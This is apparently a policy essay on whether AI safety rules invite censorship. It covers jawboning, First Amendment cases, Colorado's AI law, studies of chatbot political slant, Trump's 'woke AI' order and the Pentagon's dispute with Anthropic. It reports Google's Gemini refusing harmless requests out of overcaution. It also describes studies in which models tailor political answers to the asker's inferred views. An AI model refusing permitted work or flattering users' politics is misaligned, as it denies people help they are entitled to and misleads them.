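| A law against certain outputs | Minnesota bans AI tools that add realistic nudity to a person's picture | Yes |
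| Jawboning, or informal government pressure on a company to suppress or change speech | An official complains to a developer about its chatbot's answers on vaccines and mentions an investigation | Yes |
| A company's own content policy | A developer trains its chatbot not to write ethnic jokes | No, unless officials pressed for the policy |
| Refusal to help with weapons | A chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent | Usually not, though a law could require it |
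| Anti-discrimination duties that alter outputs | A lender adjusts its credit software because state law penalizes unequal results | Yes |

A chatbot's refusal looks the same whether it results from a law, private pressure from officials or the company's own policy, so users often can't tell which is responsible. This makes secret government pressure on AI companies hard to prove or rule out. Most complaints about "woke" chatbots concern the companies' own policies, which a law on testing AI models for weapons risks wouldn't change.

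### Why conservatives distrust the word "safety"

The suspicion that safety rules lead to censorship comes from how social media companies moderated posts. At companies such as Facebook and Twitter, "trust and safety" departments usually removed posts, and some of what they removed turned out to be true or at least arguable. In October 2020 Twitter stopped users from sharing a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped that rule in May, on the same day President Biden told the intelligence agencies to look harder at whether the virus had come from a laboratory.

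The companies made these decisions, but officials often pressed them to remove more. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) accused the White House of a months-long campaign to make Facebook, Google and Amazon censor books, videos and posts. The committee said that by the end of 2021, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies in direct response to the administration's criticism. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to the committee in August 2024 that senior officials had repeatedly pressured his staff over COVID-19 posts, including jokes, but that Meta itself had decided to take posts down.

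Conservatives also point to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 to protect computer networks and other infrastructure. During the 2020 election, its staff forwarded reports of false posts about voting to the platforms. In 2021, its director described people's ability to tell truth from falsehood as "cognitive infrastructure" that also needed protection. A Senate Commerce Committee report warned that the officials responsible were "now setting their sights" on AI, and asked members of Congress to remember CISA when they considered creating new AI agencies. CISA did not order the platforms to delete posts, and they decided for themselves how to respond. But within two years of its creation, a security agency that both parties had supported was dealing with citizens' posts.

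### The House Judiciary staff report of December 2024

In December 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which applied this history to AI. They warned that governments could use AI to censor people and could also censor AI itself.

AI makes censorship easier because software can read far more posts than human moderators can. The subcommittee had already investigated National Science Foundation grants for tools against misinformation. One recipient, a University of Michigan team, was building a system to help platforms judge posts and had advertised it as a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The researchers' own description is damning, but safety rules for frontier models would neither create such tools nor fund them. A conservative could favor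 abolishing all of those grants and still support mandatory tests for biological weapons risks.

The threat to AI itself is more relevant to safety regulation. For this threat, the staff relied heavily on the Biden administration's language about equity, bias and algorithmic discrimination, and on the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed these in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models for biological and cyber risks, protect model weights and help people recognize AI-made content. In the same document, they promised to report publicly on their models' effects on "fairness and bias" and to prioritize research on avoiding harmful discrimination.

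A company that expects regulation has good reasons to sign what the White House proposes, so the word "voluntary" does little to show that companies signed freely. Libertarians would make the same complaint about Trump's voluntary testing in 2026. But the Biden commitments did not specify what any company's model should say about abortion, immigration or the 2020 election. They are evidence that Biden's officials treated bias and bioweapons as parts of one subject, but not that anyone ordered a change in a model's political answers.

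The staff also drew on *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024* (Lukianoff, 2024). Lukianoff, who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a nonpartisan free-speech group, said that a "regulatory panic" could end with a few Americans deciding for everyone else, in the name of safety, which ideas and questions are permitted. He feared a government monopoly on advanced AI, but thought regulation was more likely to leave a handful of favoured companies. Their models might share the biases of the experts who built them, and without competitors the public could end up with a mass of official facts that nobody could trust. He recommended having many developers to prevent this.

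His testimony connects the fear of censorship to the argument about competition by arguing that officials who want to influence AI could pressure three companies more easily than three hundred. This argument is strong against a licensing system whose requirements only a few companies could meet, but much weaker against the state laws that exempt small developers.

The R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government* describes a hearing at which neither party trusted the other with AI. Some Republicans spoke about Biden's pressure on technology companies during the pandemic, while some Democrats warned that Trump would use new technology to intimidate his opponents. Each side dismissed the other's fear as exaggerated, although both fears are reasons to limit what officials can do.

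The staff recommended that Congress keep the government out of private decisions about algorithms and training data when the concern was "misinformation" or "bias". They also recommended that Congress stop funding research into censorship, stop working with foreign governments on AI rules that affect lawful speech, and avoid needless regulation that would give officials leverage over companies. Only the last recommendation counts against testing for catastrophic risks, and only if one considers that testing needless.

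### What the committee got from the companies

In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan of Ohio, asked 16 companies for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. They are the same 16 that signed Biden's voluntary commitments. That probably explains why Musk's xAI, which never signed, did not get a letter.

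The committee does not appear to have published any document from this request in which a Biden official told an AI company how its model should answer a political question. But in September 2025, Alphabet told the committee that Biden officials had pressed it about COVID-19 videos on YouTube that did not break the company's rules. Separate subpoenas about foreign censorship went to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, and produced thousands of documents about European regulators, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). Committee staff concluded from such documents that the European Commission had used more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 to press platforms on moderation, according to the committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech*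 (2026).

Evidence of pressure on social media has grown since 2024, but evidence of pressure on American AI models has hardly changed. Officials don't always put such pressure in writing, and Jordan's letters were requests, which companies can answer selectively. He has little time left to press them, because Democrats take over the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

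### The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

Biden's Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI on 3 June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". His statement gave no example of censorship.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also listed the new body's duties. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' models, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. FedScoop wrote that the main role looked "more or less the same" as before. The policy researcher Paulo Carvao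 (2025) called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick promised both to free innovators from national security standards and to hold their systems to those standards.

The institute's earlier work offers little support for Lutnick's charge. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both sets of tests measured skill in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and neither graded political opinions. The Sonnet tests also measured how well the model's safeguards held up.

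Lutnick's criticism would have applied better to the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In July 2024 the agency published voluntary guidance listing 12 risks of generative AI, including help with chemical and biological weapons, "harmful bias", and "information integrity", a category that covers misinformation. Britain separated these subjects in February 2025, when its government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

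### What the First Amendment forbids

The Supreme Court stated the rule on jawboning most clearly in *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous decision from May 2024. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The court held that the allegations, if true, amounted to a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticize speech and try to persuade companies, but they may not threaten companies to punish or suppress speech.

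This is very close to what conservatives fear from an AI regulator. The NRA complained that Vullo had used New York's power to regulate insurance, which nobody disputed, against people whose politics she disliked. The same rule would protect an AI company from a safety official who delayed a model because of its answers about immigration. But the NRA's victory had limited practical value, because in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages.

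*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, made such cases harder for ordinary users to bring. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals had sued over the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies. The court held, by six votes to three, that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not connected particular removals to particular officials or shown that it was likely to happen to them again. The platforms had started removing similar posts before much of the pressure began, and had their own reasons to do so. The majority did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought one plaintiff had shown enough to sue and that the officials' conduct was unconstitutional.

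A chatbot's users would be in a worse position than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, who could at least point to the posts that had disappeared. If an official persuades a developer to change how it trains a model, no user can identify the answer she would otherwise have received, so *Murthy* leaves users with very little legal recourse. The developer would know about the pressure and would have a good legal argument under *Vullo*, but it might prefer to keep the official happy.

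*Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, concerned Florida and Texas laws that stopped large platforms from removing some posts. The Supreme Court returned the cases to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it chooses and arranges other people's speech, and that the government may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of opinions. If the same reasoning covers chatbots, it bars states from making a developer's model more progressive and Republicans from making it more conservative. The government has more freedom to set conditions on the models it buys, as Trump's order against "woke AI" does.

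Whether the reasoning does cover chatbots is uncertain. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately in *Moody* that the answer might differ if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide what counted as hateful, because a human being might no longer be making the expressive choice. Lower courts have since handled different parts of the problem:

- In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. He later struck the law down. A person had made the video and used AI as a tool, so this was the easier kind of case.
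- In May 2025 a Florida judge let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide, and said that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.
- In September 2026 a Minnesota judge refused to suspend the state's ban on "nudification" tools, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and the company has appealed.

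The Florida case divides the right. Populists who want parents to be able to sue chatbot companies benefit if a chatbot's words get little constitutional protection, while conservatives who fear censorship need those words to get strong protection. Courts could partly satisfy both groups by protecting users' right to receive information while still allowing lawsuits over dangerous products, but they haven't worked out how to do this.

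Rules that only require disclosure can also raise free-speech problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because it forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. Governments have more freedom to require companies to disclose plain facts. A rule requiring reports on a model's "bias" would be easier to challenge than one requiring reports on its skill at cyberattacks, which is much closer to a factual matter.

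### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado went further than any other state in regulating AI decisions. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI that made or substantially influenced important decisions in areas such as education, employment, health care and housing, according to Alston & Bird. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended differences in results. The law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historical discrimination".

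xAI sued on 9 April 2026. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* recounts, the company complained that Colorado was forcing developers to give up the objective search for truth and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would make it change its training data and the standing instructions it gives its model, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. If a court agreed, the state would have to show a compelling reason for the law and that no less restrictive one would do.

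The federal government joined the case two weeks later with a different argument, based on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It said that companies required to prevent unequal results would end up adjusting their systems by race and sex, and that the law's exception for diversity openly permitted some discrimination. In a Justice Department press release (2026), Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's civil rights division, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* linked the intervention to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which had said that Colorado's law might force models to produce "false results".

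Suppose hiring software considers 500 applicants from each of two groups and recommends 100 from group A and 60 from group B. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, so group B's rate is 0.6 of group A's. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so an employer might want the software to recommend 80 people from group B. If the software had been marking applicants down because of their postcode, removing that factor could raise group B's number and make the predictions more accurate. If the predictions were already sound, the employer could reach 80 only by lowering the standard for group B, and the Justice Department's objection would apply.

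The free-speech argument is stronger for chatbots than for software that produces a score rather than an opinion. Colorado's law did not treat a general chatbot as high-risk merely for answering questions, provided that its owner had a policy against generating "discriminatory or harmful" content. A developer who wanted to be sure of that exemption therefore had a reason to adopt a speech code that included the vague term "harmful."

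Colorado replaced its law without a court ruling on the dispute. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had been asking legislators for changes for two years, signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It requires companies to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, and it gives those people certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law omits the bias audits and the diversity exception, as Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported. It also drops an exemption for small businesses that use AI, so the critics' victory was only a partial one for small companies. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry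 and the federal government.

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Colorado has agreed not to enforce either version until two weeks after the judge rules on a request to block the law, and xAI doesn't have to file that request until the state finishes writing its regulations. The docket showed no such request by mid-November. The repealed law remains useful to its opponents. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal against state laws still singled it out.

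Colorado's SB 24-205 is the best American example of a law that could have changed AI outputs for reasons many conservatives reject. Legislators wrote it to regulate discrimination directly. It did not grow out of testing AI for weapons risks, which it never mentioned.

### From testing for bioweapons to suppressing opinions

The fear that safety testing will end in censorship is a claim about a series of events, each of which has to happen:

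1. Congress lets an agency test frontier models for their ability to help make biological weapons.
2. The agency gains leverage because companies need its approval or its goodwill.
3. Officials stretch "safety" to include misinformation, bias or hateful speech.
4. They use their leverage to change what models say about disputed subjects.
5. The courts don't stop them.

Safety rules give officials a lot of leverage if they include a power to block releases, but little if they only require companies to publish a safety plan. But rejecting safety laws doesn't remove officials' leverage. In June 2026 the government used export controls, a power that no AI safety law had created, to force two Anthropic models off the market.

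CISA's history and the government's list of 12 AI risks make it plausible that officials would stretch the word "safety". There is much less evidence that they would use their leverage to change AI models' political answers. Biden's officials pressed social media companies about particular posts and subjects, but nobody has published a comparable message to an AI company. *Vullo* forbids officials from threatening companies over speech, but *Murthy* makes such threats hard to challenge in court, so a determined official might get away with them for years.

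Each additional event required makes the whole series less likely. If the testing law passes and each of the four later events has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, there is about a 6% chance that all four happen. Those odds are invented, but a 6% chance of political control over chatbots would be worth taking seriously. However, a libertarian who makes this argument is reasoning from precaution. He is asking Congress to give up the benefits of testing because of a harm that nobody has yet shown, and he rejects that kind of argument when safety advocates make it about AI.

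Supporters of testing can reply that catastrophic risks have nothing to do with viewpoint. To test for biological risk, evaluators might ask a model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure and compare its answers with those of experts. A conservative chatbot and a progressive one with the same knowledge of virology should get the same score. Laws can be limited to such risks. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by large numbers of deaths and injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere. Amodei's June proposal would limit the government's veto to four technical dangers. CAISI's duties under Lutnick suggest that the Trump administration also thinks catastrophic risks can be separated from viewpoint.

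The critics' best answer is that lists of catastrophic risks sometimes include more than weapons. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside biological and cyber risks, until the company dropped the category in 2025. That same year, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, and the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models included it among four major risks. Evaluators who test for manipulation have to choose some beliefs and measure how far a model can shift them, and somebody then has to decide which shifts are harmful. An official who made that decision about political beliefs would be judging viewpoints, even if the concern about safety was sincere.

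A statute could exclude persuasion and require the agency to publish its tests, which would make it much harder for officials to stretch the meaning of safety unnoticed. Such a statute would not prevent an official from raising a model's politics in a private conversation about its release date. The Senate Commerce Committee's own recommendation, that Congress make agencies' communications with private companies more transparent, is more useful for that problem than a ban on testing. A public log of every contact between testers and developers would give a court some of the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked.

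## Political slant in AI models and the federal order against it

Conservatives worry that officials could influence a chatbot's politics, but many also think companies have already made their chatbots progressive. Their usual example is Google's Gemini app, which started generating pictures of people in February 2024 and changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. Elon Musk was among the critics who called Google "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024). Google stopped the app from generating people about three weeks after launching the feature.

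Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed the app's image errors on two failures. Google had tuned the app to show a range of people, because a user who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range, such as historical scenes. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

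On this account, Google chose to aim for diversity but did not choose the absurd results. Conservatives are right that a company's value judgment made its product less accurate. But there is no sign that an official asked for that judgment, and an image tool's errors are weak evidence of how a chatbot answers questions on abortion or taxes. Researchers have measured political slant in chatbots' answers in several ways, and the results depend a good deal on the method.

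### Questionnaires

The oldest way to measure a model's political slant is to give it a political quiz made for people. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz, and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center. All six leaned left on all three. On 1,540 Pew survey questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 57% to 63% of the time. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the range was 75% to 82%.

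They then took the 500 most partisan questions and added a sentence about who was asking.

| What the asker said | Questions on which the models answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

A model with fixed left-wing opinions would not change its answers this much. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Most also guessed that the questioner was a researcher, pollster or academic. So part of the left lean that researchers find may come from models tailoring their answers to researchers.

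A conservative could reply that most people don't announce their party before asking a question. That is a good reply if models treat an anonymous user in an ordinary chat the same way they treat an anonymous user giving them a multiple-choice test, but the test format itself often revealed that the user was a researcher.

Quiz scores also depend on how the quiz is given. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight smaller models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most of the models scored as left-libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all changed the scores considerably. A single political compass result is therefore weak evidence about any particular model.

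### Paired prompts and graded answers

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that is closer to ordinary chatbot use than a quiz, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for help with a Democratic argument about health care, and the other for the same help with a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

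Anthropic wrote the test and used its own model as the grader. It also ran Claude with standing instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. These choices could have favoured Claude, although Gemini got the top score. When GPT-5 regraded a sample, its grades for even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time. Their grades differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that ignored the request, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

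Paired prompts are good at detecting whether a model helps one political side more than the other. But the overall score doesn't show which side got the worse answers, and a model could write equally good essays for both parties while favoring one whenever a user asks what to think.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative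 ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, one response in 100 were about politics, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased.

Both companies defined bias themselves and graded their own products by that definition. A company can use such tests to check whether its new model is better than its last one, but the results should not convince anyone who already distrusts the company. Anthropic did publish its prompts and grading instructions, so its critics can run the test themselves.

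### Ratings by users and conversations with a disguised researcher

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the political slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven.

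Raters perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of Musk's xAI, which advertises its freedom from bias. Google's models did best, little more than a year after the Gemini images. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's models, which raters on average couldn't distinguish from neutral.

The agreement between Democrats and Republicans is the best evidence that the slant is more than a conservative grievance. But the ratings measure how an answer sounds, and Hall acknowledges that a correct answer may not seem neutral. The method works best on questions of values. For example, one model's answer to the researchers was that abolishing the death penalty promotes fairness, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. A rater can notice that omission without resolving a factual dispute.

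*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) came closest to observing chatbots in normal use. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In each, a scripted user revealed randomly assigned politics through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with whoever was asking, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without moving towards their views, and answered almost nobody else. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems did not change their positions for any user.

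Claude's result shows how much a paired-prompt test can miss, since Anthropic's own test had rated Claude models at 94% and 95%. The Grok results contradict the view that chatbots lean only to the left. Timoneda also found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. A developer can change a chatbot's politics between releases, and users have no easy way to notice.

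### Where the slant comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on sample answers and on judgments of which answers are better.

Models probably acquire some of their slant in the first stage of training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of open-source models and found that all of it skewed left. The political stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' behaviour, and in most cases the correlation was present before later training. This does not prove that the data caused the behaviour, and the companies with the most popular chatbots do not publish their data. But the skew in the data could explain the slant without political intent on anyone's part.

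The effect of human feedback is harder to separate from that of the pretraining data. During training, developers usually replace human raters with a reward model, which predicts the scores raters would give. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that these models carry over biases from their own pretraining, so a political slant that seems to come from the raters may have come from the pretraining text.

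Training after pretraining can also add political preferences. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven families of models before and after this training, and found that in six of them it moved the model towards the position of the developer's own country or region. The study measured national loyalties rather than left-right slant, but it shows that a company's choices after pretraining can give a model a political preference. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed models score as more culturally progressive than models anyone can download, which might reflect such choices or other differences between the two groups.

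The Gemini episode is the clearest case in which safety training played a part. Google had tuned the app to avoid violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, and the model became too cautious about much else. Training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents might spill over in a similar way, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model favour one side on the death penalty. A company can also reduce the slant without removing such training. When Hall and his colleagues instructed models to take a neutral stance, users found the answers less biased and rated them as better.

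### What Trump's order requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies to federal agencies and affects developers only through what agencies buy. Agencies may buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
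- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Contracts must also require the vendor to pay for removing a model if the vendor loses the contract for breaking its terms and failing to fix the problem in a reasonable time.

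In December, the White House budget office (OMB) explained how to apply the principles. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers every language model an agency buys, but not free open-source models. It excludes national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

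An agency may ask for more, including the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It may also ask what the vendor changed to comply with any government other than the federal one, which would include Colorado and the European Union.

OMB did not set a passing score or prescribe a test. Each agency decides from the vendor's documents whether a model complies, and can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. An article in Lawfare criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A single official score might have been worse, given how much test results depend on the method. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

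The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, first proposed tougher terms. Its March 2026 draft would have let officials test a model for bias and truthfulness at any time without disclosing their methods, and end the vendor's contract if it failed, according to LexBlog. A revised draft required contractors to ensure that models were "developed and monitored" under the principles, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* noted. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected. The final clause took effect on 19 October and overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's own policies, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

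The next day the Pentagon told its buyers that they had to comply with the White House directives. It gave them sample contract language to adapt to the risk of each purchase, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

### Buying a product and influencing its maker

In the order, Trump concedes that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace, but argues that it has a duty not to buy inaccurate ones. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer veterans' questions has good reason to care whether the answers are true, and no company has a right to a federal contract. Vendors can also satisfy much of the neutrality principle by disclosing their models' instructions and test results, and the order's terms are public, unlike most informal government pressure on companies.

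In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy against prostitution. The court held that the government may decide what it is paying for, but may not use its money to control what recipients say outside the programme. Under that ruling, the government can probably set conditions on the chatbot an agency uses. Trump's order is less clear, because it covers how developers build a model, and they usually sell much the same model to everyone. A company could give the government's chatbot separate instructions and leave its public one unchanged, but it might find one version for all customers simpler.

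Libertarians have reason to worry about the government's purchasing power even when no company is required to sell to it, because a company that wants federal contracts will keep its models from giving answers that might offend the officials who award them, especially if the standard is vague. Hall observed in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to define or measure bias, or "how to avoid sliding into government censorship". When Trump signed the order, he also went beyond purchasing and encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

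It is hard to tell whether the order has changed any chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized Claude's neutrality as the administration's campaign against "woke AI" intensified. But Anthropic says it has trained its models for traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, so the order is a more likely reason for the publicity than for the training.

The order also names DEI as a dogma, defining it to include the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", but gives no example of right-wing bias. If a Democratic president told agencies not to buy models that favour "dogmas such as climate denial" and let officials decide what that meant, the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff would surely call it censorship. They objected to much vaguer language about bias in Biden's voluntary commitments. OMB left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the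 principle, which helps a little. A conservative who wants to be consistent could keep the demands for accuracy and disclosure and drop the list of disfavoured ideas.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was over how the military could use Claude, not the opinions in its answers. But it shows that the government can go far beyond declining to buy a company's models.

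Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

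On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also bars other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Few conservatives or libertarians could have objected if Hegseth had just bought from another company instead. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* adds that all federal agencies received orders to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA's March draft would have written a similar demand into ordinary contracts by licensing the government to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose", as Baker Botts pointed out.

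The lost contract was worth about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue as of August, too little for its loss to put much pressure on the company. Losing customers who also work for the Pentagon could cost far more. A smaller company with the same objections might not have been able to refuse.

The conservative case for Hegseth is about who commands the armed forces. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, argued that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. On this view, elected officials and Congress should decide how the country fights, and a contractor's software might be built into many systems before its limits become a problem. This is a good argument for removing Claude from military systems, and it extends to contractors who build those systems, but it is a weaker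 argument for telling civilian agencies to stop using Claude.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude by the Pentagon or its contractors posed a national security risk that the law covers.

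Critics think the ruling stretches a law meant for different threats. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress had explained which dangers it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a risk.

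Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

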